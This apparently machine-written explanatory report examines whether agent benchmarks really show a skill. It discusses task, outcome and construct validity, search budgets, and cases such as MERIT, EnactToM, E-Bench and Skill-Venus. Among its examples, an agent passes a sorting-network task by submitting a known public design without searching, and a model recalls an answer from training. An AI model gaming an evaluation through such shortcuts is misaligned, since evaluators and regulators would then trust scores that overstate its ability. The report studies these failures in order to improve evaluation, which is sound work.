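# Validity of Capability Evaluations for AI Agents: Success, Efficiency and Luck

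## What a test of an agent's skill has to show

In a capability evaluation, an AI system attempts a set of tasks, and evaluators infer from the results what it can do. Developers use these evaluations to compare models and decide which to release. Regulators have begun to rely on them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. An evaluation is valid to the degree that its results support the conclusions people draw from them, and many researchers doubt that current evaluations are valid. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the limitations of benchmarking. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST that was open for comment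 until March 2026, describes consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge".

Agents make the problem harder because they may take thousands of steps, and very different routes can lead to the same pass. Little happens between question and reply when a test asks a model one question and checks the reply against an answer key.

### The parts of an agent test

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by searching files, running code or sending messages. That software, called the scaffold, consists of prompts, tools, and a loop that carries out each of the model's actions and feeds the result back to it. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The harness is the software that sets up each task, runs the agent and grades the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary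 for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make much the same distinctions but acknowledge that they are less clear in practice, since some benchmarks come with their own scaffold.

The vocabulary is also unsettled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and the grading software an "evaluation harness", so "the harness" can mean either. A score measures the model and the scaffold together. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which adding a missing tool raised performance by more than 10% without any change to the model.

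A run is one attempt at one task. It ends when the agent stops or reaches its budget, which is a limit on time, money, actions or tokens (the chunks of text in which models read and write). The grader then usually inspects the state in which the agent left its environment. For example, Anthropic points out that a flight-booking agent can report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The run log is the full record of what the agent was given, did and submitted, and a pass rate leaves out almost all of it.

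### Four claims behind one score

Suppose an agent passes most of the tasks in a benchmark of some target skill, meaning the skill the benchmark's designers want to measure. Readers of the score tend to take it as support for four claims at once:

1. The agent can do these tasks.
2. The agent has the target skill.
3. The tasks need the skill: no agent lacking it can pass within the stated limits on tokens, actions and time.
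4. The agent used the skill: the skill contributed to what it did in the run.

With a sound grader, the score is direct evidence for the first claim. The others take further argument.

Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One could conclude that it will also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached expert human mathematical reasoning. The first conclusion is easier to support because the two kinds of problem draw on similar techniques. The second is about what they call a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can measure directly, and it covers much that Olympiad problems don't test. Most target skills are constructs in this sense. Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against discarding the result altogether, because poor evidence of reasoning may still be good evidence about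 textbook algebra.

The third claim fails more often than one might expect. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models the questions from six benchmarks of visual understanding and left out the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The team then took a small text-only model, trained it on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark without the X-rays, and tested it on held-out questions. It beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model that cannot take in an image has no visual skill, so those questions did not, as a set, need any. (Whether the image-reading models looked at the images when they had them is a different matter, and belongs to the fourth claim.)

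A case from agent memory shows the difference between the fourth claim and the first. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) built a benchmark called MERIT, in which an agent handles a series of sessions with the same customer. In one session the customer might agree to a partial refund but tell the agent not to issue it yet; in a later one the agent has to issue the right amount. In early trials, some agents issued the refund straight away. The later session then began with the refund already in the database, so the agent could pass without recalling anything. Mishra and Mishra changed the grader to credit only changes made during the session being graded. The problem was rare, affecting 22 of 9,940 sessions in a pilot, but nobody could have detected it from the pass rate.

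An agent can also have the right information and fail to use it. In MERIT's hardest tasks, the customer revises a fact before the agent must act on it. One memory system gave the agent the correct latest value 55 times, and the agent acted on it 30 times. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the automatic check tends to miss values that the agent has reformatted, and the model, GPT-4.1 mini, was not a strong one. Still, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports a related pattern across 13 models and nine environments. Its experiments altered the past experience available to agents and measured whether their decisions changed. Agents consistently relied on raw records of earlier attempts, but they often disregarded or misread condensed lessons, even when they had no other experience to use. One cause was that the model could already do some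 tasks from what it had learned in training, so an agent could pass them without using the lessons.

The claims are not independent. If the tasks need the skill, a pass shows by definition that the agent has it. A pass also comes close to showing that the agent used it. If the agent had passed without using the skill, an otherwise identical agent without the skill could have passed the same way, and the task would not have needed it. Use does not show need, however, because an agent may consult its notes about a refund when it could have asked the customer again. Need is therefore the most valuable of the four claims to establish, but also the hardest, because it concerns every agent that lacks the skill and an evaluator can test only some of them.

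Taken literally, the definition also rules out any task that a guess can pass. In practice, evaluators compare an agent's success rate with a floor, the score reached by an agent that plainly lacks the target skill. This floor can be high. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from a set of spatial puzzles and found that three models answered 0 to every instance of one task and 3 to every instance of another. Those constant answers scored 51% and 43%. A model that scored 55% on the first task would be only four points above the floor, though someone who saw only its score might call it half competent.

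### Task, outcome and construct validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which audits ten agent benchmarks, gives two conditions that together allow a score to support a conclusion about an agent's skill. The first is task validity, which holds when a task can be solved if and only if the agent has the target skill. The second is outcome validity, which holds when the grader reports a pass if and only if the task was solved.

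Their example of broken task validity is τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it, and a good agent should recognise this and leave the booking alone. An agent that returns empty replies also leaves the booking alone, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks without any knowledge of airline rules, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The check on the booking works correctly in these cases, but the tasks are flawed because an agent can pass them by doing nothing. Their example of broken outcome validity is SWE-bench Verified, which has agents repair real bugs in open-source software and grades each repair by running tests. If the tests are incomplete, an incorrect repair can pass.

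Task validity requires that an agent succeed if and only if it has the skill being tested, which is probably too strict a standard to meet in full. Any realistic task requires several abilities. For example, an agent with an excellent memory will fail a memory task if it cannot produce the required file format, and that failure is not evidence about its memory. The "if" half therefore holds at best for agents that have all the other abilities the task requires. Designers can work towards the "only if" half, that no agent succeeds without the skill.

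Construct validity, a broader idea than task validity, is whether a test measures the quality it names. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things like personality that they could not check directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. A benchmark can have task validity but lack construct validity. For example, every task in it might require the agent to remember a refund amount, but its developers might publish the total as a score for "long-term memory", which surely also covers remembering a customer's preferences or the reasons for an earlier decision.

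The same paper is the largest review of the subject so far. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Expert reviewers, 29 in all, read the 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks and metrics it used, and what its authors claimed.

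Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most, 78.2%, defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in the rest readers cannot tell real differences from noise. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, but this category was broad enough to include suggestions that a benchmark's design better captured users' intentions.

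Bean and colleagues turn these findings into eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that, sample tasks representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models having seen the tasks in training, use statistics, analyse the errors, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity. They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and find it generally valid as a test of school mathematics but less clearly so as a test of "logical reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension.

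The percentages warrant some caution. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential ones.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" name different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks when scored by accuracy. A general ability might drive all these scores, and the labels might still be fine, but then a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark would be no special evidence of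 reasoning. All of the benchmarks were single exchanges, so the result may not carry over to agents.

### How a result can mislead

The most obvious error is to pass an agent that hasn't shown the skill, often because it took a shortcut that avoided the need for it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked an agent to discover an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list in order. The best network was already public, and the agent submitted that design. Its run log contained no independent search, but the grader awarded full marks. The paper distinguishes between shortcuts that are available and shortcuts that an agent uses, so a leaked answer file does not invalidate a run in which the agent never uses it.

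A pass can also come from luck. Some of the memory systems in MERIT returned a customer's old and new details together without marking which were newer. An agent that picked one of two values at random would be right about half the time, and its passes would look the same as those of an agent that remembered which value was current. Repeated runs help separate luck from skill, as do statistics such as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all of them do.

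A pass can mean less than it seems to if it took too much money or time. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) cites a system by Greenblatt that solved visual puzzles at an estimated cost of around $400 each. People solve one in about 30 seconds. A correct refund is of little use to a customer who has given up on the chat, and a grader that checks only the final state of the database will miss the delay. Anthropic's sample design for a refund test tracks response times as well as pass or fail for this sort of reason.

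A test can also produce false failures, which are failed runs by an agent that has the target skill. SWE-bench Verified has produced both false failures and false successes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. One set of tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, so many correct repairs failed. The rate for all 500 problems in the benchmark is presumably lower, because the audit covered only those that a strong model kept failing. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It evidently remembered the answer to one of them from training, since its written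 reasoning drew on the software's later release notes.

### Why need depends on the budget

An agent that lacks a skill can sometimes succeed by search instead, if it can list candidate answers and check each one. For example, suppose a lock has a four-digit code and signals whether each attempt is right. An agent that knows nothing about the code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the lock with one try, a 1 in 100 chance with a hundred different tries, and is certain to open it with 10,000 different tries. In general, B different tries among N equally likely candidates succeed with probability B/N. Whether opening the lock requires knowledge of the code therefore depends on B, the number of tries allowed.

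Brute-force search can solve some of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a well-known benchmark released in 2019 to test the ability to infer an unfamiliar rule from little evidence. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The example pairs also provide a way to check guesses, since a program that reproduces all of them has a fair chance of being the right rule. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition in 2020 solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) quotes an interview in which François Chollet, who created the benchmark, says that crude enumeration of programs could solve ARC at human level, given the right programming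 language to search in.

Language models later made the search much better informed. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* describes a system by Berman that had a model write candidate programs, scored them on the example pairs and revised the best over several generations. The system reached 53.6% at about $29 a puzzle. A later one by Pang, which kept a library of reusable concepts, reached 77.1% at about $2.56 a puzzle. The 2020 program is a cleaner case of search without skill than either of these, because it had only a list of operations and a computer, while the language models presumably used some grasp of the puzzles to write candidates.

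Searching well may itself be a skill, perhaps the one being tested. The ARC Prize Foundation more or less accepts this and defines intelligence as solving new tasks with few resources. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of small interactive games, therefore scores agents on how many actions they take compared with people, partly to penalise blind trial and error. However, only moves that change the state of the game are counted, not reasoning steps or internal tool calls. An agent that has worked out the rules of a game can still try thousands of plans internally without lowering its score.

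A tight budget can fail agents that would have succeeded with a larger one. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents whose performance kept rising as their token allowance grew by orders of magnitude, so a low limit would have understated what they could do. They add that a limit that stops an agent early distorts a measurement of its general capacity for cyberattacks, but is part of what the evaluator is testing if the claim is about one model with one scaffold and one budget. In both cases, a claim that tasks need memory has to state the token, action and time limits under which they need it.

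### An invented example: the agent that keeps notes

Suppose a company tests a customer-service agent on 100 tasks, each spread over several sessions. In an early session, the customer settles something with the agent, such as a partial refund or a new delivery address, and in a later session the agent has to act on it. The harness clears everything the model has read between sessions, but the agent may write notes to a file and read them later. The harness runs each task five times, and the agent passes 320 of the 500 runs (64%). The target skill is keeping useful notes and acting on them. The company wants to know whether the agent needs its notes for these tasks and whether it uses them.

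The 64% settles neither point. Some of the tasks may not depend on an earlier session, as was true of half the tasks in MERIT, the closest real counterpart. An agent with no memory scored between 83% and 100% on that half and zero on the other, or roughly 42–50% overall. In the invented benchmark, too, an agent could pass without opening its notes if the customer repeats the agreed amount when coming back, or if the new address is already in the order system. With a large enough budget, it might also read through every past order until it finds the figure it wants.

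The 180 failed runs are just as hard to interpret. In some, the agent may have written nothing down. In others, it may have written down the right amount but refunded a different one, as happened in MERIT. And in some, it may have refunded the right customer the right amount but failed because it entered "$40" and the grader accepted only "40.00".

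## Building tasks that cannot be done without the skill

The easiest time to make a task require a skill is during its design. The designer states the skill, works out what an agent without it could not know or do, builds the task around that gap, and then verifies that the gap is real. Finding the gap takes care, because an agent without the skill may have an easy way to complete the task that the designer missed.

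*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives an example from tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know, believe and want. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. The model is asked where Anne will look for it. It could reach the correct answer, the kitchen, by tracking Anne's outdated belief, or just because forks are usually in kitchens. If the fork starts in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, the correct answer is the bedroom, and a model that relies on where forks usually are would get it wrong.

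For the invented agent that keeps notes, the designer can create a gap by keeping the agreed detail out of the order system and the customer's later messages, and by limiting the agent's questions to the customer. The detail should also be hard to guess, such as a refund of $37.40 on a $92 order rather than a refund of half the price.

### A worked case: EnactToM

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that follows most of this procedure. In each of its 300 tasks, a team of agents, usually three, must put objects in the right places and leave cupboards and fridges open or closed in a simulated household. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms and send only a few messages, and it may hold private facts, called secrets. The target skill is "functional" theory of mind, which the paper defines as acting on what partners know. It distinguishes this from "literal"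 theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about what partners know.

In one task, only one agent knows which kitchen cabinet a picture frame belongs on, and that agent cannot enter the kitchen. A second agent knows where the frame is but not where it should go. Each agent can send one message. In a run that Juneja and colleagues examined, the first agent spent 15 turns on other jobs before sharing what it knew. By then, the second agent had guessed the wrong cabinet and told a third agent to put the frame on it.

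A coding agent writes each task by starting with a formal goal and deriving the shared description and the secrets from it. Secrets may include facts and constraints, such as a room the agent cannot enter, but not instructions on how to coordinate. In early versions, some secrets included instructions on whom to ask and where to pass the answer. Agents followed these word for word and nearly always passed, without having to work out what anyone knew. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed this restriction on secrets as an experiment, the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.

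The formal goal combines physical conditions, such as a bowl being on a table, with conditions about knowledge. The knowledge conditions use an operator K, where K_A(p) means that agent A knows the fact p. This holds once A has observed p or received a message about it. The operator can be nested, so K_A(K_B(p)) means that A knows that B knows p. For example, let p be the fact that the bowl is on the table, and suppose B puts it there while A is in another room. K_B(p) holds immediately. K_A(p) holds once B reports where the bowl is, and K_A(K_B(p)) holds once A has also learned that B knows p.

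A goal's depth is the number of nested operators it contains. At depth 1, an agent only has to obtain a fact. At depth 2, it has to consider what another agent knows, and at depth 3, what another agent knows about a third agent's knowledge. The benchmark stops at depth 3 because deeper nesting is hard even for people.

Each candidate task then goes through three checks:

- **Depth check.** A program counts the nested operators in the goal and rejects the task if the depth differs from the one requested.
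- **Judging models.** Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 each score the task from 0 to 1 on eight criteria. They consider whether every agent is necessary, whether the secrets avoid prescribing a strategy, whether the specifics are in the secrets instead of the shared description, whether that description matches the formal goal, whether every part of the goal matters, whether constraints such as closed rooms really get in the way, and whether the formal goal is sound. The eighth criterion depends on the type of task. In cooperative tasks it is whether the agents depend on each other, and in tasks with private side-goals it is whether those goals create tension. Both models must give an average of at least 0.65 and no score below 0.5.
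- **Revealed-secrets run.** Agents attempt the task with every secret revealed to all of them. If they fail, the pipeline rejects the task, because the difficulty must come from something other than missing information, such as an object nobody can reach.

The last check removes a lot. Without it, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even for agents with full information.

### What the models scored

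Juneja and colleagues ran seven models three times on each task. The functional score is the share of runs that met all the physical conditions. For the literal score, each agent answered questions at the end of the run about what its partners knew, such as what another agent would say if asked whether a cabinet was open. The "hard" and "standard" halves of the benchmark differ in the example tasks that the coding agent worked from when generating them. Leading models had failed 90% of the examples for the hard half and 80% for the standard half.

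| Model | Standard: functional | Standard: literal | Hard: functional | Hard: literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| O3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

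No model passed any hard task in all three runs, the standard Juneja and colleagues emphasise to guard against luck. The literal scores averaged 45.0%. The paper concludes that models can often state what their partners know but cannot reliably act on it.

The hard tasks show a large gap, but the way the benchmark was built probably accounts for some of it. According to an appendix, the pipeline keeps a task only if a target model fails it with partial information and passes it with full information. Tasks are therefore selected partly because a model failed to act correctly, and there is no matching filter for wrong answers to the questions. On the standard tasks, four of the seven models have a higher functional score than literal score, two have a lower one, and one has equal scores.

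The models also seem to have been tested on only 40 of the 150 tasks in each half, because the reported percentages fit that number. Zero successes in 40 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Three of the models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2, had missing runs, which count as failures.

### Would an agent that ignored its partners fail?

The revealed-secrets run shows that agents can complete the task by moving around the house and handling objects once they all have the information. If agents pass with the secrets revealed and fail when they are hidden, the likely cause is that information did not reach the right agent. A manual review supports this explanation, attributing 37 of 40 sampled failures to communication problems such as withheld facts and wasted messages.

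An agent that ignores what its partners know might still pass. It might guess the right cabinet or search the rooms it can enter. It might also send out every fact it has in a fixed order, without considering who needs what. Each of these approaches can satisfy the physical conditions.

To find out whether a task needs the target skill, evaluators would have to run agents that lack the skill on the same tasks with the same budget. One agent could be prevented from sending or reading messages. Another could be set to broadcast its secrets until it had no messages left and to act on whatever it received. If either agent passed a task regularly, that task would not need the target skill.

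The coding agent is instructed to do something close to the silent version: remove every message from the intended solution and ask whether the agents could still reach the physical goals. But the coding agent answers this question itself, and no run in the pipeline enforces it. The check would also show only that the agents must communicate, so it would not rule out the broadcasting agent. Broadcasting should fail when messages are scarce enough, but tested agents get twice the messages and turns of the revealed-secrets run, which makes broadcasting more likely to succeed.

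The depth check does not solve this problem, because it applies to the formal goal, while the grader checks only the physical conditions. The K operators are used only to generate the questions at the end. A goal could have depth 3 because it includes a chain of knowledge about a fridge, yet any agent in the kitchen could satisfy the grader by opening the fridge. In one logged run, an agent opened a fridge on turn 3, which met the physical condition, but never told a teammate who was supposed to know.

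Juneja and colleagues also checked 50 tasks by hand and judged the depth valid in 49, but their test was whether the outermost agent in the chain could observe the fact directly. This is good evidence that the questions about knowledge are meaningful, but much weaker evidence about the physical task. Also, 112 of the 300 tasks have depth 1, which on the paper's scale means that an agent has to notice a gap in its own knowledge but doesn't have to model what anyone else knows.

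Some evidence does suggest that the tasks require the skill. The coding agent must include at least one physical action that depends on information another agent holds, and the judging models must check that the goal is still non-trivial without the knowledge conditions. Pass rates also rose when secrets prescribed a strategy, which suggests that working out whom to tell is part of the difficulty. On balance, most of the tasks probably require agents to share information, but it is unclear whether they require an agent to model what its partners know.

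### Two tests of agents that ignore beliefs

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows why the missing run matters. It adapts an existing household benchmark so that a model coordinates two people, Alice and Bob, who may have outdated beliefs about where objects are. The model can send them messages, have them explore, or assign them an object to move. An assignment has to name the place where the recipient believes the object is.

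Yin and colleagues ran three simple scripts on the same 43 tasks, and the results help in interpreting the models' scores. A script that worked from people's beliefs completed 42 tasks, one that explored first completed 39, and one that worked from the objects' true locations completed only 13. The exploring script's result suggests that searching can largely replace knowing what people already believe, although the other two results alone would suggest that the tasks require attention to beliefs. The exploring script is not a perfect example of an agent that ignores beliefs, because it may still have made some use of what people learned on the way. It took about 14% more steps in total than the script that started from beliefs, so a tighter step limit might have separated them.

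In the second half of the study, five agents each propose times for five meetings, trying to disrupt existing appointments as little as possible. Two of them learn that one of their own appointments can no longer move, and in the private version of the task they tell only one colleague. Each agent should propose the best plan given what it knows, so the correct answer for an agent that hasn't been told about the change may be a plan that would fail.

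In practice, the same plan was usually right for all five agents. Yin and colleagues submitted the best plan for the real calendars on behalf of every agent, and it was correct in 466 of 485 cases (96%), more than any tested model achieved except Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This happens because an uninformed agent wrongly believes it has an extra option. The best plan for the real calendars still works on that agent's calendar, and is wrong only if the extra option would have been cheaper.

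Only 19 cases, from six scheduling problems, separated the perspectives in this way. Gemini solved all 19, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 10 each, and the two smallest models solved none. The sample is small, but these cases are better evidence about perspective-taking than the other 466. A designer could have built more of them by running the copied plan first.

Yin and colleagues also ran a control similar to revealing the secrets, giving the coordinating model a correct account of what Alice and Bob believed. Qwen3.5-27B then completed 30 of 40 household tasks instead of 22, so difficulty with beliefs probably explains some of its failures. Qwen3.5-9B completed 1 instead of 2. Using the supplied beliefs, it correctly answered 216 of 218 direct questions about where to send someone, but in most of its household runs it explored at length and never assigned anyone a job, so its failures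 on the full task are poor evidence that it cannot reason about beliefs.

### Withholding information and tools

A more direct way to create a gap is to hide necessary information so that the agent can get it only by acting. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does this with 323 tasks in simulated versions of a video game, a music service and a meeting planner. The tasks target multi-step tool use, in which the agent must find hidden information, combine tool calls and then change the state of the product correctly.

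The model that writes the tasks can query the whole database and run code, while the agent being tested has only the product's ordinary functions, such as searching for a song or booking a room. Zheng and colleagues call these differences an information gap and a tool gap.

To preserve the information gap, the pipeline rewrites each request to give a rule instead of the values the rule produces. For example, an agent might have to add the unavailable songs among the user's favourites to a playlist without being told which songs they are or how many there are. The data are synthetic, so a model cannot have learned them from the public internet. Guessing is very unlikely to work because the final database must match the expected changes exactly, and these average about 25 per task. Every task requires at least three changes, so an agent that does nothing cannot pass.

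To verify each task, the pipeline first has three strong models attempt it with the database and code access restored, and at least two must reproduce the expected changes. Like the revealed-secrets run, this checks that the task is sound when nothing is hidden. The pipeline then discards tasks that a weak model solves easily. This removes some tasks with shortcuts, but a weak model may fail for many reasons other than lacking the particular skill being tested.

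E-Bench-Code, a variant of E-Bench, closes the tool gap but leaves the information gap open. Agents can write programs that call the product's functions but still cannot query the database. The average success rate of 11 models rose from about 55% to 64%, and the number of tool calls per task fell from 60 to 16. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 12 points and overtook Kimi-K3, the leader on the original version. Some of the original difficulty therefore came from making and tracking dozens of calls without code. The gains were largest on tasks that required filtering and collecting large amounts of data, and smallest on those that depended on exact thresholds, such as a room's capacity.

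This makes E-Bench's claim about what its tasks require unusually secure, but the claim is fairly broad. Because the data are hidden, an agent must interact with the product to pass, but it may not need each of the six narrower abilities that the benchmark uses to label its tasks, such as "precise boundary judgment".

### Keeping the tasks on which a skill helps

Evaluators can also generate many tasks and keep those on which the skill turns out to matter, instead of designing a gap. This is simplest when they can give the agent the skill or withhold it. In *Skill-Venus* (2026), by Ant Group's Venus Team, a "skill" is a package of written instructions and files that an agent can load, for example on how to produce a certain kind of report. Agents attempt each generated task with and without the relevant package, using the same tools and budget.

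The strict form of the filter would keep a task only if some agent passed with the package and failed without it. *Skill-Venus* is more lenient. It includes a task in its collection of nearly 100,000 if the score is higher with the package in at least one paired comparison. Its benchmark of 250 tasks has stricter requirements. For a task with a single package, at least one of three models must score 0.8 or more out of 1 with the package, and at least 0.2 more than it scores without it. A task could therefore qualify even if that model scored 0.6 without the package. For a task with several packages, removing any one of them must lower the score.

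On the filtered tasks, having the package available raised the share of runs that fully completed the task from 13.9% to 59.0% across 11 models. But the tasks were chosen because packages helped on them, so this increase does not show how much packages help in general. On SkillEval-v1, a benchmark built by others, the right packages raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by about 13 points, compared with 50 points on *Skill-Venus*.

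A task can also get through such a filter by chance. Suppose a package is useless, and an agent passes a task half the time with or without it. In a single pair of runs, the agent will pass with the package and fail without it a quarter of the time. If three agents each make one pair of runs, the probability that at least one shows this pattern is 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58%. A filter that accepted one such result would keep more than half of such tasks. The remedy is to repeat the runs before selecting tasks, then measure the gain again in fresh runs.

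However, chance cannot explain most of the gain in *Skill-Venus*. Kimi-K3.1-Pro does not appear among the models that built or selected the tasks, and its average score still rose from 39% to 81%. A more serious limitation is that a package can help one agent while another does not need it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fully completed 29% of its runs without a package. The filter finds tasks on which a skill helps at least one agent, which does not show that the tasks cannot be done without the skill.

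### Rating what each task demands

Before running any agent, a designer can also ask which abilities a task seems to require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called ADeLe, which rates tasks on 18 scales. These cover areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and features such as how unusual or long the task is. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more. The story of an object moved while someone is away might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess, so a question with four options scores 75%.

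The team wrote a description and examples for every level and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people on a sample of the questions. A benchmark's demand profile is the distribution of ratings across its questions, and designers can compare it with what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Many benchmarks failed this comparison in one of two ways. Some lacked specificity, meaning that they also required abilities they were not supposed to measure. A set of civil service exam questions labelled as logical reasoning also made considerable demands on almost every other scale, so a low score could reflect a lack of knowledge. The reasoning questions in LiveBench had a similar problem. Other benchmarks lacked sensitivity, meaning that they covered too narrow a range of the ability they named. TimeQA, which tests reasoning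 about time, was one of these, so a high score on it is weak evidence of ability on harder problems of the same kind.

Very few questions made a demand on only one scale, and Zhou and colleagues judged that using only those would badly skew the selection. To measure an ability, they instead use the questions at each level of its scale that make no higher demand on any other scale. They then estimate the level at which a model would succeed half the time. Designers of agent tasks could adapt this selection rule by making the target skill the most demanding part of the task, even if it is not the only part.

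A high rating does not show that a task requires the skill, because it describes how the task looks to a rater, not the routes an agent might take. A rater would surely have said that the chest X-ray questions described earlier required vision, yet a text-only model did well on them. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) built on the method in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They consider a related worry, that it is circular to have a language model rate the tests that language models take, and reply that the rater only applies criteria written by human experts. That is a fair defence of the ratings' consistency, but a consistent rater can still miss a shortcut. ADeLe is best used to screen out poorly targeted tasks before the more expensive runs.

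### Purified tasks and real work

The main objection to building tasks this way is that a task that needs only one skill doesn't resemble real work. A customer-service agent has to remember a refund while following company rules, reading an irritated message and using a slow order system. Prunty and colleagues think it highly likely that deployed systems will face combinations of demands that no test included. An agent might do well on tasks that test only memory and still forget the refund when it has to handle all these demands at once.

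Hu and colleagues reply that the right test depends on the question. If a product could harm its users, it may be reasonable to demand that it cope with any situation, however complex. If the question is whether a model has an ability, the test should isolate that ability, because a model can fail a complicated test for many other reasons. They discuss a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Models that had handled the story well failed when the bag was made transparent, and some researchers took this as evidence against theory of mind in the models. But a model might fail the new version because it doesn't connect transparency with seeing the contents, and in a later experiment people also did worse on such variations.

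A task can require memory along with five other abilities, so the objection is also wrong to assume that only simple tasks can require a skill. The extra demands mainly make failures harder to interpret, and control runs can help with that without changing the original task. In the invented benchmark, the company could keep the irritated customer and the slow order system, and run each task again with the agreed refund stated at the start of the later session. If the agent still failed, the cause would be something other than its notes.

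Researchers still have to test how well abilities measured separately predict performance on new mixtures of demands. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict from the demand ratings which questions an AI model would answer correctly. They scored this predictor by how often it ranked a question the AI model got right above one the AI model got wrong, where guessing gives 0.5. The average score was 0.84 on new questions from benchmarks used in training and 0.75 on benchmarks left out of training. Demand ratings are therefore useful for predicting performance on new benchmarks, but the predictions are clearly less accurate there. The study used text questions, and the performance of agents may well be harder to predict.

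Prunty and colleagues apply the idea to jobs. They asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how much various abilities mattered for their work, and matched the answers to the measured abilities of six AI systems. The resulting scores show how well a system's strengths fit a job, but not whether it is good enough to do it, because the employees rated how important each ability was and not what level the job required. The researchers therefore recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to pilot. They compare them to an aptitude test, which helps to shortlist job applicants but does not replace a probationary period.

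## Testing the benchmark with agents that lack the skill

Before scoring any real agent, a designer can run a few agents whose results should be predictable. An agent that does nothing should fail, and so should one that acts at random or one that lacks the information or tool the task is about. A reference solver, which is a script or agent that already has the solution, should pass everything. Any surprise points to a fault in the tasks or the grader. In the invented benchmark for the agent that keeps notes, the runs might look like this:

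| Trial agent | What it does (invented example) | Expected result | What a surprise suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | Ends every session at once | Fails | The right final state is the same as the starting state |
| Random | Issues a refund of a random plausible amount | Almost always fails | The answer is too easy to guess |
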